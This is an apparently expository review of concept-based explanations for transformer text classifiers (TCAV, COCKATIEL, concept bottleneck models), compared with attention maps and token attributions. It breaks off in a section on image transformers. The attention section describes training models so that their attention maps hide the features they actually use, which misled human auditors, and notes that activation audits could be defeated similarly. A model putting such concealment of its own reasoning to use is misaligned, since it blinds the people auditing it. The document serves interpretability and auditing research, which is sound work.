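# Explaining Transformer Classifiers by Discovering Concepts in Their Last-Layer Activations

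## What a concept explanation of a classifier consists of

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "sport" or "business" for a news story. Many text classifiers are transformers, neural networks that turn text into long lists of numbers and use them to compute a score for each class. The scores come without reasons, so a concept explanation adds a short list of ideas that a person can recognise, such as "boring film" or "praise for the actors". Each idea has one number for how strongly it is present in the text and another for how much it changes the prediction. The methods that produce these lists look for the ideas in the network's internal vectors rather than directly in the input words. They were first developed for image recognition, and much of the evidence for them still comes from that field.

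### From a review to a class score

Suppose a classifier receives the review "The plot is thin and the jokes are older than I am." It first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and puts a special token, [CLS], in front of them. Each token becomes a vector. A stack of layers (12 in BERT-base) then updates every vector using information from the others, so the vector for "thin" comes to depend on "plot". The [CLS] token doesn't stand for a word, so its vector starts out the same for every review and gathers information from the other tokens at each layer. After the last layer, the classifier passes only the [CLS] vector to the head, a small network that computes a score for each class, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

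Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, made this recipe standard: train a general language model on unlabelled text, add one output layer, and fine-tune the result, which means continuing the training on labelled examples of the task. With a single output layer the last step is short enough to write down. If a is the final [CLS] vector, the score of class k is

s_k = θ_k · a + b_k

where θ_k holds one weight for each entry of a, and b_k is a constant.

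Concept methods split the classifier f into an encoder h, which turns the input x into an activation vector a = h(x), and a head g, which turns a into class scores, so f(x) = g(h(x)). Because the head has no other input, two reviews with different wording but identical activations would receive identical scores. Anything in a review that affects the decision must therefore affect it through the activation, which makes the activation a good place to look for reasons.

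The activation does not hold everything in the review. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) cites work by Behrendt and colleagues showing that other tokens and earlier layers carry useful context that the final [CLS] vector loses. The head also need not use everything the activation holds. With a one-layer head, any change to a that is orthogonal to every θ_k leaves all the scores unchanged. A topic can therefore be easy to read off the activation and have no influence on the prediction, which is why concept methods measure a concept's presence and importance separately.

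### Concepts as directions

The obvious way to read an activation would be entry by entry. This mostly fails, because single neurons rarely match single ideas. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, describe the usual alternative, which is to treat a concept as a weighted combination of neurons, in other words a direction in the space of activations. Given r such directions w_1, …, w_r, a method rewrites the activation as

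a ≈ u_1 w_1 + u_2 w_2 + … + u_r w_r

where the concept coefficient u_j states how much of concept j the review contains. An activation of several hundred numbers shrinks to perhaps twenty coefficients.

When the head is a single linear layer, its response to a direction is also easy to compute. Concept j contributes u_j (θ_k · w_j) to the score of class k. If the review above had a coefficient of 2 on a "tired jokes" direction, and each unit of that direction raised the negative score by 0.7, the concept would add 1.4 to that score.

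Researchers can check how much the rewriting loses. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) note that an exact reconstruction of the activation leaves the classifier's output unchanged, because the head receives the same vector. For an inexact reconstruction, they prove that the error in the output is at most the reconstruction error times a constant, which depends on how sharply the head's output can change with its input. This result holds for any set of directions, whether or not they mean anything to people. Researchers on language models call the assumption that human ideas correspond to directions the linear representation hypothesis. A method that relies on this assumption can return a direction that nobody can name.

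### The four steps, and a finished explanation

Methods that discover their concepts follow four steps. They collect activations, decompose them into concepts, score the importance of each concept, and interpret the concepts for a human reader. Jourdan, Picard and colleagues (2023), in *COCKATIEL*, applied these steps to RoBERTa, a transformer closely related to BERT, after fine-tuning on IMDB film reviews.

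Jourdan and colleagues start with texts that the model places in one class, whatever their true label, because the aim is to explain the model. They take whole texts or split them into sentences, run each piece through the encoder, and stack the activations into a matrix. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which allows only zero or positive entries, then splits this matrix into concept directions and coefficients. To score each concept's importance, they randomly scale the coefficients down, rebuild the activations, pass them through the head and record how much the output varies. A concept that the head ignores produces almost no variation. Finally, they delete words or clauses from a sentence one at a time and measure how each concept's coefficient changes. The deletions that lower a coefficient most indicate which words express that concept.

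With 20 concepts per decomposition, three dominated the importance scores in each class. Jourdan and colleagues named the negative ones "the worst movie", "middling movie" and "boring movie". The positive ones were the favourite movie, the technically good or interesting movie, and the good comedy or family movie. The explanation also includes example sentences with the relevant words coloured by concept. It thus separates a review that condemns a film from one that is lukewarm about it, though the classifier labels both "negative". The same procedure applied to an LSTM, a simpler recurrent network, found only one important concept per class, roughly "positive language" and "negative language".

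The concept names are the most subjective part of the explanation. Jourdan and colleagues chose them by hand after looking at the highlighted words, and they concede that another person might choose differently. The names affect what a reader concludes from the explanation, but not the coefficients or importance scores.

### Explaining a model or building one around concepts

COCKATIEL is a post-hoc method, meaning that it explains an already-trained classifier. The alternative is to build the concepts into the classifier from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) did this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* by resizing one layer of a network to one neuron per concept and training each neuron to predict a human-annotated concept. The final prediction uses only those neurons. In the notation used here, the output of h is the list of concepts.

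One bottleneck model for knee X-rays first estimates ten clinical findings, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and grades the severity of arthritis from them. A radiologist who sees that the model has mistaken an artefact for a bone spur can correct that value, and the model then recalculates the grade. The effect of this design on accuracy depended on the task. On X-rays, the best bottleneck models had a slightly lower root mean square error than an ordinary network (0.418 against 0.441). On a task with 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misclassified 19.9% of photographs and an ordinary network 17.5%.

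Koh and colleagues also argued against post-hoc explanation. When they used linear probes to predict the same annotated concepts from the ordinary network's activations, the error on the bird attributes was 9.3%, against 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models. A network that wasn't trained on a concept may not represent it along a direction. This counts against looking for concepts chosen in advance. It counts less against methods that take whatever directions the activations contain, though someone then has to work out what those directions mean.

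Bottleneck models need concept annotations for their training data. They can also suffer from leakage, in which the concept values carry information about the class beyond the concepts themselves. This can happen when the concept layer and the final layer are trained together. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept predictions back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful there, so the bottleneck only appeared to be interpretable.

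Later work has removed much of the annotation burden. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a label-free variant that prompts a language model for a list of concepts and uses an image-text model in place of human annotators. For text, *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) converts a fine-tuned classifier into a bottleneck model. A small language model proposes topics for each document, a clustering step merges them into concepts, and the method adds the concepts in order of importance. A parallel layer without concepts captures what the list misses. The method removes this layer once its influence stops falling.

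Some of these conversions are called "post-hoc concept bottleneck models", which is confusing because they produce a new classifier, and an explanation of the new classifier may not hold for the original. Explaining the original classifier can also involve a second one, since rebuilding its activations from concepts and passing them through its head gives a classifier that runs entirely on concepts. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, suggest using this second classifier in place of the original where accurate explanations matter most. In their image experiments, this lowered accuracy by 2 to 5% with 30 or more concepts. COCKATIEL also changes the original classifier slightly. To get activations without negative entries, Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU, which sets negative values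 to zero, inside RoBERTa's head.

Whether a person supplies the concepts or an algorithm discovers them is a separate choice. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck models use supplied concepts and COCKATIEL discovers its own, but Bhan and colleagues build a bottleneck model from discovered concepts. Supplied concepts have a meaning from the start and suit a user with a specific suspicion, such as that a classifier of job applications relies on gender. Discovered concepts can reveal a pattern nobody thought to look for.

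Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one prediction, for example, that the model classified a review as negative mainly because of the phrase "middling movie". A global explanation covers a whole class or the whole model, for example, that a few concepts have most of the influence across all the reviews the model classifies as negative. A concept can matter a great deal in a few reviews but little on average, so local and global explanations can differ and both be correct. COCKATIEL provides both, with class-wide importance scores and word-level highlights for single texts.

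### TCAV, the starting point

The line of work that leads to COCKATIEL starts with Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, a post-hoc and global method with supplied concepts. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, wanted to let a user without machine-learning expertise ask a trained network how much a given idea matters to a given class. Their standard example is whether stripes matter to "zebra". (The conference version appeared in 2018, the date most later work gives.)

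For the film classifier, the idea might be slow pacing. The user collects a few dozen reviews that complain about it and a set of random reviews, and runs both through the encoder. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. A linear classifier used to test what a network's activations contain is called a linear probe. Its boundary is a flat surface in activation space. The concept activation vector v_C is perpendicular to that surface and points towards the slow-pacing examples.

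So far this shows only that the activations contain the concept. To find out whether the head responds to it, Kim and colleagues nudge the activation of an input a tiny distance ε along v_C, scaled to length one, and see how the score g_k of class k changes:

S_{C,k}(x) = lim_{ε→0} [g_k(h(x) + ε v_C) − g_k(h(x))] / ε = ∇g_k(h(x)) · v_C

This is a directional derivative, the slope of the class score in the direction of the concept. A positive value means a little more slow pacing would raise that review's score for "negative". The TCAV score is the share of inputs of class k for which the slope is positive. A TCAV score of 0.9 for "slow pacing" and "negative" would mean that a little more slow pacing would raise the "negative" score of 90% of negative reviews.

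Any set of examples, even a random one, yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a new random set of contrasting examples each time, and keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test rejected "dotted" as a concept behind "zebra" despite its high score.

They also tested TCAV on a task where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then measured accuracy on pictures without captions to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption. For cabs, all four networks relied on the picture, and TCAV gave the picture concept a high score. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture the more often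 the captions were wrong, and the TCAV score for the picture concept rose too. The test is small, but few explanation methods have been compared with a known answer.

If the head is a single linear layer, the gradient of the class score with respect to the last-layer activations is θ_k for every input. The slope θ_k · v_C is then the same for every review, so the TCAV score at this layer can only be 0 or 1. It shows the sign of the effect but not its size. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitude of the slopes instead.

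Researchers still use the first half of the method. Bhan and colleagues compute their vectors by subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from the average of texts with it. *FastCAV* (2025) replaces training the linear classifier with a faster computation and produces similar explanations. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) raised a more serious limitation in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected examples for, and the number of possible concepts is unlimited.

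Their method, ACE, automated the choice of concepts by cutting the images of a class into segments and clustering the segments by their activations. It still used TCAV to score the clusters. Zhang and colleagues' method, ICE, replaced the clustering with a matrix factorisation that can be reversed. This makes it possible to measure how much of the model's output the concepts preserve, and to explain single images as well as classes. CRAFT, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), automated part of the search for the right layer by splitting an unclear concept into sub-concepts at an earlier layer. It scored the importance of concepts by varying their coefficients instead of taking derivatives. COCKATIEL applied CRAFT's factorisation and scoring to text and automated the search for the words behind each concept, but a person still has to name the concepts.

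## When to use concepts rather than attention maps or token scores

Attention maps and token attributions, the two main alternatives to concept explanations, both highlight words. An attention map shows weights that the transformer computes while making a prediction, and a token attribution estimates how much each token affects the class score. Both need less preparation than a concept explanation, so concepts are worth the extra work only when highlighted words are misleading or don't show what the reader needs to know.

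### Three outputs for one review

Attention is the step in which a transformer layer mixes information between tokens. From each token's vector the layer computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. With one row per token, these form the matrices Q, K and V, and the layer computes

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k), output = AV

where d_k is the length of a key vector. Row i of A holds the weights with which token i collects the value vectors of all the tokens. The weights in a row are positive and sum to one. An attention map for a classifier usually shows the [CLS] row. BERT-base runs 12 of these computations in each of its 12 layers, so one review has 144 maps, and somebody has to pick one or average them. (Each computation is called an attention head, which has nothing to do with the classifier's head g.)

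Token attributions start from the class score s_k instead. Occlusion removes one token, or replaces it with a neutral one, and records how far the score falls. Gradient-times-input estimates the same fall without removing anything. If e_t is the vector with which token t enters the network, its score is

e_t · ∂s_k/∂e_t

This is what the fall would be if the score changed in a straight line as e_t shrank to zero. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, drops the straight-line assumption. It moves the whole input from a neutral baseline e′ to the real text e in small steps and averages the gradient along the way:

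(e_t − e′_t) · ∫₀¹ ∂s_k(e′ + z(e − e′))/∂e_t dz

These scores add up to the difference between the text's class score and the baseline's. All three methods would give identical results in a purely linear network with a baseline of zero. Their results differ because transformers are not linear.

For the review in the previous section, the outputs could look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Explanation | "The plot is thin and the jokes are older than I am." | Meaning of the numbers |
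|---|---|---|
| Attention map | full stop 0.24, jokes 0.17, thin 0.14, older 0.09, all other tokens 0.36 | share of the [CLS] token's attention, in one attention head |
| Token attribution (occlusion) | older 0.8, thin 0.7, jokes 0.5, plot 0.2, other tokens near 0 | fall in the "negative" score without the token |
| Concept explanation | tired jokes 1.4, weak story 0.9 | the concept's contribution to the "negative" score |

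### The case against attention maps

An attention map is appealing because it shows weights the network uses. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that for these weights to be a faithful explanation, they should also roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction.

They tested mainly LSTMs with a single attention layer on top. To check the first condition, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On IMDB film reviews, τ averaged 0.37. On a task that separates hockey posts from baseball posts, it averaged 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the averages rose to about 0.65 on both tasks. This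 suggests that much of the disagreement arises because the LSTM adds information from surrounding words to each word's vector, such as the one for "waste", before the attention layer weights it.

For the second condition, Jain and Wallace kept the rest of the network fixed and changed only the attention weights. Shuffling them at random often barely changed the prediction. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the substitute weights highlighted "was", but the model output 0.01 both times. There were exceptions, such as a task that detects diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words identify the positive cases and moving attention away from them did change the prediction.

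Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights instead of rearranging them. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. In 84 to 90% of texts, depending on the dataset, neither this nor removing a randomly chosen weight changed the class. They then removed weights one by one until the class changed. In every model with an encoder, ranking weights by gradient needed fewer removals than ranking by attention on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the reverse. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again points to mixing.

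Neither pair of authors tested a transformer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, did, and they found a problem that follows from the algebra. An attention head contributes AT to the layer's output, where T holds the value vectors after a linear projection. T has one row per token, but its rank cannot exceed the length of a value vector, which is 64 in BERT-base. For a text of n > 64 tokens there are therefore non-zero matrices Ã with ÃT = 0, and

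(A + Ã)T = AT

The altered weights produce the same output, and so the same prediction. To remain valid attention weights, each row must still sum to one and contain no negative entries. Keeping the sum at one removes one more dimension. Softmax never produces an exact zero, so a small enough change keeps every weight positive. Each row can thus vary in at least n − 65 independent directions, or 114 for a review of 179 tokens. The output does not determine the weights, a property called non-identifiability.

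Brunner and colleagues suggest looking only at "effective attention", what remains after subtracting the part of A that T cancels. It equals raw attention for texts of up to 64 tokens, and the two increasingly differ for longer texts. In BERT, raw attention peaks at a separator token in the middle layers and at punctuation in layers 10 to 12. Both peaks disappear in effective attention, so an analyst who saw 0.24 on a full stop might be interpreting an attention weight that has no effect.

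Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, showed that a developer can exploit the gap between attention and use. They added a penalty to the training loss,

−λ log(1 − total attention on the forbidden words)

which rewards the network for moving attention away from chosen words. In one experiment they attached a random Wikipedia sentence to each film review and made the review itself the forbidden part. A BERT classifier that could not see the review was right 50.4% of the time, which is chance. With ordinary training, BERT reached 90.8% and placed 59% of its attention on the review. With the penalty it reached 90.9% and placed less than 0.01% there, although nothing else in the text could have told it the answer.

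Manipulated attention also misled people. Pruthi and colleagues trained LSTMs to tell surgeons from other physicians on biographies in which gender was a strong clue, then showed highlighted examples to three graduate students. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when attention was ordinary and 0% when it was manipulated, though the manipulated model still used gender. In a simpler network without an encoder, the forbidden words' vectors grew longer during training. An attention map shows only the weights, so it can miss a large contribution from a word with a tiny weight and a long vector.

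### What survives of each side

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlations but not their substitute attention weights. The attention layer had learned its weights together with the rest of the network, but no trained model had produced the substitutes. Jain and Wallace had also searched for substitutes separately for each text, which makes them easy to find when the model reduces a 179-token review to a single number. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

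Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether attention mattered in these tasks. Making all the attention weights equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news task and from 0.775 to 0.706 on a diabetes task. Attention made little difference on the news task, so we can't use that task to draw conclusions about attention.

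For their best evidence, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a small network that sees each word in isolation and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. On IMDB, it scored 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the LSTM's attention weights, so the LSTM's attention contained real information about which words matter. They also trained complete models to imitate the LSTM's predictions with different attention. Weights from one such model scored only 0.700 in the small network.

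Even under Wiegreffe and Pinter's stricter conditions, however, two models can agree in their predictions while their attention highlights differ. On IMDB, one of the imitations matched the original model's F1 score with considerably different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention can support a plausible explanation, meaning one that makes sense to a reader, but they warn against treating it as the only faithful explanation.

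Later work has tried to repair attention as an explanation. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that Brunner and colleagues ignored how the network computes attention weights from queries and keys, which means the size of the key vectors also affects whether the weights are identifiable. In *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, Naim and Asher (2024) project the weights onto a unique version that still sums to one, called efficient attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter's alternative weights had the same efficient attention as the originals, and swapping one efficient attention matrix for another changed the predictions. This answers the objection that attention has no causal role. However, their proof that efficient weights are never negative does not hold in general. For three tokens with attention weights 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and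 one-dimensional value vectors 1, 0 and −1, the projection gives 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

Attention also seems to matter more in some tasks than in others. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes evidence that attention weights were essential for explaining models that compare two texts. Classifying a single text is harder to explain with attention maps, because several passages may each be enough to determine the predicted class. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) restricted a human study to tasks where attention agrees with other importance measures, and still concluded that attention was unsuitable for increasing people's trust in a model.

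Attention weights can also be nearly the same when a model's behavior differs. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model told not to use a certain word. The share of attention on that word in the instruction was 0.011 when the model used the word anyway and 0.012 when it didn't.

An attention map can reasonably suggest which words matter to a fine-tuned BERT classifier, but it is poor evidence in an audit, especially if the developer had a reason to hide something.

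### Token attributions have problems too

Token attributions avoid the main objection to attention, since they measure or estimate a change in the output. But Jourdan and colleagues list three faults: people can manipulate them, similar inputs can receive different explanations, and some methods partly reconstruct the input instead of explaining the decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check for the last fault, which is to replace trained weights with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. In their image experiments, guided backpropagation, a gradient method, produced nearly the same explanation after they randomised the network's upper layers.

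The methods also contradict one another. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared nine variants on three tasks. They measured, among other things, how fast performance fell as they masked the highest-scoring words, how well the scores matched human annotations, and whether models with similar internal activations received similar explanations. These are the averages over all their measures for BERT, scaled from 0 to 1:

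| Method | Inference between sentences | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input, combined by length | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Gradient-times-input, combined by averaging | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Occlusion | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| Random scores | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.19 |

The first two rows both use gradient-times-input, which gives one value for each entry of a token's vector. They differ in how they combine those several hundred values into one score. Averaging lets positive and negative values cancel. Taking the length of the vector avoids this but discards the sign, so the score no longer shows whether a word counted for or against the class. This detail, which a user may never see, mattered more than the choice between gradients and occlusion.

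Occlusion did worse than random scores on film reviews, which averaged 835 tokens, likely because the reviews were redundant. If a review condemns the film five times, removing any one complaint changes the prediction little, so every complaint looks unimportant. However, Jourdan and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Fel and colleagues in which occlusion was more faithful than several gradient methods, including Integrated Gradients, on LSTMs and BERT. The two studies used different tests, and the ranking of these methods is unsettled.

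Recent work has tried to improve attributions by combining the two families. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) starts from Shapley values, which give each token its average contribution over all possible subsets of the other tokens. Calculating them exactly requires a prediction for every subset, which is impossible for a text of ordinary length. The paper replaces these predictions with a quantity that takes less computation. It multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and averages over all layers and attention heads. In the simplest version, the value of a set of tokens is the sum of these averages between [CLS] and the tokens in the set.

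Treating a set's value as a plain sum means the method takes little compute, but it also means the Shapley calculation adds nothing. A token contributes the same amount whichever tokens are already present, so its Shapley value is just its own product of attention and gradient. As Eggen and colleagues acknowledge, the scores are only as faithful as this substitute is to the real model.

The quality of an attribution also depends on how the classifier was trained. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) fine-tuned LegalBERT, a BERT trained on legal text, with and without a penalty meant to reduce stereotypes. They explained both versions with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and tested whether the top-scoring tokens alone were enough to reproduce the prediction. The penalty left accuracy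 unchanged but made the explanations worse on this test in all five training runs. A meaningless penalty built from shuffled word pairs had the same effect. An attribution method that works well on one classifier may therefore work less well on another with the same accuracy, so it needs testing again after retraining.

### Where and what

Even a perfect token attribution shows only where in the text the evidence is, so the reader has to guess what the classifier took from it. A high score for "older" in the example could mean that the classifier recognised a complaint about stale jokes, or that it responds to any mention of age. A concept explanation is meant to distinguish these possibilities by comparing the review with others that produce a similar activation.

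One word can also express several concepts, and a token score merges them. For a linear head and an exact reconstruction of the activation, the effect of removing token t on the score of class k is

Σ_j (change in u_j) × (θ_k · w_j)

where u_j is the coefficient of concept j and w_j its direction. Suppose that removing "older" lowers the "tired jokes" coefficient by 1, which takes 0.7 off the negative score, and also lowers an "old-fashioned charm" coefficient by 1, which adds 0.7. Occlusion gives "older" a score of zero, although the classifier responded to it in two ways.

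The difference is larger when explaining a whole class. Averaging token scores over thousands of reviews gives a list of influential words, but the list doesn't separate "thin" plots from "thin" walls. A concept can group "the plot is thin", "nothing happens" and "I kept waiting for a story", which share no informative word. It can also capture a lukewarm tone that no single word expresses.

Concept explanations are incomplete because the decomposition is approximate, and whatever it fails to reconstruct is missing from the explanation. Token scores from Integrated Gradients avoid this problem because they account for the entire difference in the classifier's score between the text and the baseline, even if a reader can't tell what the individual token scores mean.

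### Does the last layer avoid the problems of attention?

Jourdan and colleagues claim that COCKATIEL avoids the complexity and non-identifiability of attention layers because it factorises the activations of the last layer. This is correct for the factorisation, which uses the activation h(x) and not the weights that produced it. If two sets of attention weights give the same output, they also give the same activation and the same concepts.

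The argument also applies to Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated models. Their penalty hides the forbidden words from the attention map, but the information still has to reach the activation, or the classifier could not use it. A concept method could in principle find it there, though their experiments did not include one. A developer who expected an audit of the activations might design a penalty to defeat it too. The factorisation is also ambiguous, because different sets of concepts can sometimes reconstruct the same activations equally well.

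The case for concepts over token scores is weaker when a reader wants to know which words express a concept, because that takes token attribution. COCKATIEL deletes words and measures the change in the concept's coefficient. This is a form of occlusion that needs only the encoder's inputs and outputs, so it avoids the problems of attention, but the highlights it produces still have the problems of token attribution, including redundancy. If three sentences each complain about the jokes, removing one may hardly change the coefficient, and the highlights will understate all three.

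Eggen and colleagues did the opposite and brought attention into a concept method. Their second method calculates TCAV's slopes for each token separately and uses attention weights to combine the results. They report that attention can add useful information this way. The user supplies the concepts, so the result does not show whether attention would help discover them.

### Choosing between them

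The choice depends mainly on the question. If someone wants to know why a classifier rejected a particular application, token scores show directly which parts of the application affected the decision. Someone who already suspects particular words can skip the scores and replace "she" with "he" to see whether the prediction changes. Attention maps suit questions about how information moves between tokens inside the network, preferably after removing the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. Concepts suit questions about a whole class, such as what the classifier treats as a sign of a negative review, and cases where nobody knows in advance what to look for.

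Which methods are usable depends on the available data and access to the model. Occlusion needs only one text and the ability to run the classifier, so it works on a model behind a web service. Attention maps and gradient methods need the model itself. Discovering concepts needs access to the activations and the head, and a collection of texts large and varied enough for patterns to repeat. A concept that appears in only two of a thousand texts will probably not get its own direction.

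A concept method is worth setting up for a classifier that will handle thousands of texts. Most of the work comes at the start, when the method processes the whole collection and a person names perhaps 20 concepts per class. After that, each new text needs one pass through the encoder and a small calculation to find its coefficients, plus one pass per removed word if the reader wants highlights. An attention map needs no computation beyond the prediction itself, and gradient-times-input adds one backward pass through the network. Integrated Gradients repeats the forward and backward passes at every step, often dozens of times. Occlusion runs the classifier once for each token, so a review of 179 tokens takes 179 extra runs. For a single disputed decision, it is usually quicker to compare two token attributions and then edit the words on which they agree.

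## Choosing the layer, the token and the texts

Before decomposing activations, the user of a concept method chooses which layer to take them from, which token's vector to read and which texts to run through the encoder. These choices limit what the method can find. For example, if a layer represents all negative reviews in nearly the same way, no decomposition of its activations will separate "tired jokes" from "weak story".

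### Where to cut the classifier

A transformer can be cut at several late points. In COCKATIEL, Jourdan and colleagues cut inside RoBERTa's head, between the dense layer that transforms the [CLS] vector and the output layer that computes the class scores. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, find concepts with a sparse autoencoder called ClassifSAE. They cut just before the head in encoder models such as BERT, and one transformer block before the end in decoder models such as GPT-J, which classify a text by generating a label as the next token. Poché and colleagues also explain a decoder, Llama-3-8B, but cut after its last block.

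| Study | Classifier | Where h ends | What g contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jourdan and colleagues | RoBERTa | after the first layer of the head | the output layer |
| Le Bail and colleagues | BERT, DeBERTa | after the last encoder layer | the whole head |
| Poché and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | after the last block | the step that scores possible next tokens, limited to the class labels |
| Le Bail and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia, Mistral, Llama | after the second-to-last block | the last block and the scoring step |

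The main reason for cutting late is that it leaves a simple head. If g is a single linear layer, a concept with a given coefficient always adds the same amount to a class score. If g includes a transformer block, the concept's effect can depend on the other concepts and on the rest of the text. Fel and colleagues also proved in 2023 that some importance scores are optimal for a cut at the second-to-last layer. Finally, some methods run g repeatedly while they search for concepts, and Le Bail and colleagues point out that these methods become slower the earlier the cut.

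Cutting the network before the last block can also make the concepts look more complete than they are. The equation f(x) = g(h(x)) requires everything that affects the decision to pass through h(x). A single token's vector meets this requirement after the last block but not one block earlier, because the last block adds information from the other tokens to it. If a decomposition loses part of the vector at the earlier point, the classifier may recover the missing information from those tokens.

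Most experience with cutting a network at a late layer comes from image networks. Poché and colleagues followed that practice but concede that language models may behave differently.

### When the decomposition needs positive numbers

Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the activation matrix A by UWᵀ. U and W have no negative entries, so neither does their product, and the closest it can get to an activation of −0.8 is 0. Many image networks apply a ReLU just before the point where concept methods split the network, so every entry there is zero or positive. The LSTM that Jourdan and colleagues trained also had a ReLU at that point, but a transformer's final vectors usually contain both positive and negative entries.

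For RoBERTa, Jourdan and colleagues therefore added a ReLU after the first layer of the head. They also fine-tuned the model, but they do not say whether they added the ReLU before or after fine-tuning. The order matters because a model trained with the ReLU can adapt to it, whereas adding the ReLU after training discards every negative entry that the output layer has learned to use. Jourdan and colleagues state that their method does not compromise the model's accuracy, but they do not compare RoBERTa's accuracy with and without the ReLU.

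Poché and colleagues put a ReLU just before the cut in DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and T5, fine-tuned both, and treated the results as separate models called DistilBERT+ and T5+. They did not apply non-negative factorisation to the unmodified versions. For such models they recommend sparse autoencoders, or independent component analysis, which works with negative numbers and is easier to set up.

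If someone adds a ReLU to a classifier only to make an explanation possible, the explained model is no longer the deployed one. In *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) raise the same objection to concept bottleneck models, which replace the classifier's head. The developer can avoid this problem by including the ReLU from the start and deploying that version, which takes little extra work when the classifier needs fine-tuning anyway.

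An auditor who receives a finished classifier has a harder choice, because adding a ReLU and fine-tuning again produces a second classifier. The auditor can check how often the two agree, but they can agree on nearly every text for different reasons. A decomposition that accepts negative numbers is safer. Another option is to write each activation as a = a⁺ − a⁻, where a⁺ holds the positive entries and a⁻ the absolute values of the negative ones, and to factorise the two parts side by side. Subtracting the rebuilt parts gives a vector that the original head can take as input. This leaves the classifier unchanged but doubles the length of the vectors to be factorised.

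### Which token's vector to read

In an encoder model, [CLS] is the natural choice because the classification head takes its vector as input. In a decoder, a token's vector depends only on the text up to that token, so a vector from the middle of a review contains no information from the ending. Le Bail and colleagues put each news story into a prompt, followed by a numbered list of categories, and train the decoder to continue with the right number. They extract the vector of the token just before that number. The model predicts its answer from this vector, which can draw on the whole story.

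Reading one vector per text keeps the data small but loses the link between concepts and words. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024) also keeps the vectors of individual words. Its method, LACOAT, clusters these vectors and treats each cluster as a concept, so the word "trump" can belong to one concept as a verb and to another as the name of a tower. To keep the clustering manageable, LACOAT drops words that occur fewer than five times and samples 20 occurrences of each remaining word.

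At the last layer, however, the extra vectors cannot explain the decision, because changing any vector other than [CLS] after the last block does not change the scores. Yu and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to look for the most influential vectors at layer 12 of their sentiment classifiers and found only [CLS]. Word vectors can affect the scores one block earlier, because the last block moves information from them into [CLS].

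### The same problem in image transformers

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and treats each patch as a token. Many versions also add a [CLS] token and classify the picture from its final vector. Older image networks, called convolutional networks, typically average the vectors of all T locations in the picture before the head reads them:

s_k = θ_k · (a_1 + … + a_T)/T + b_k

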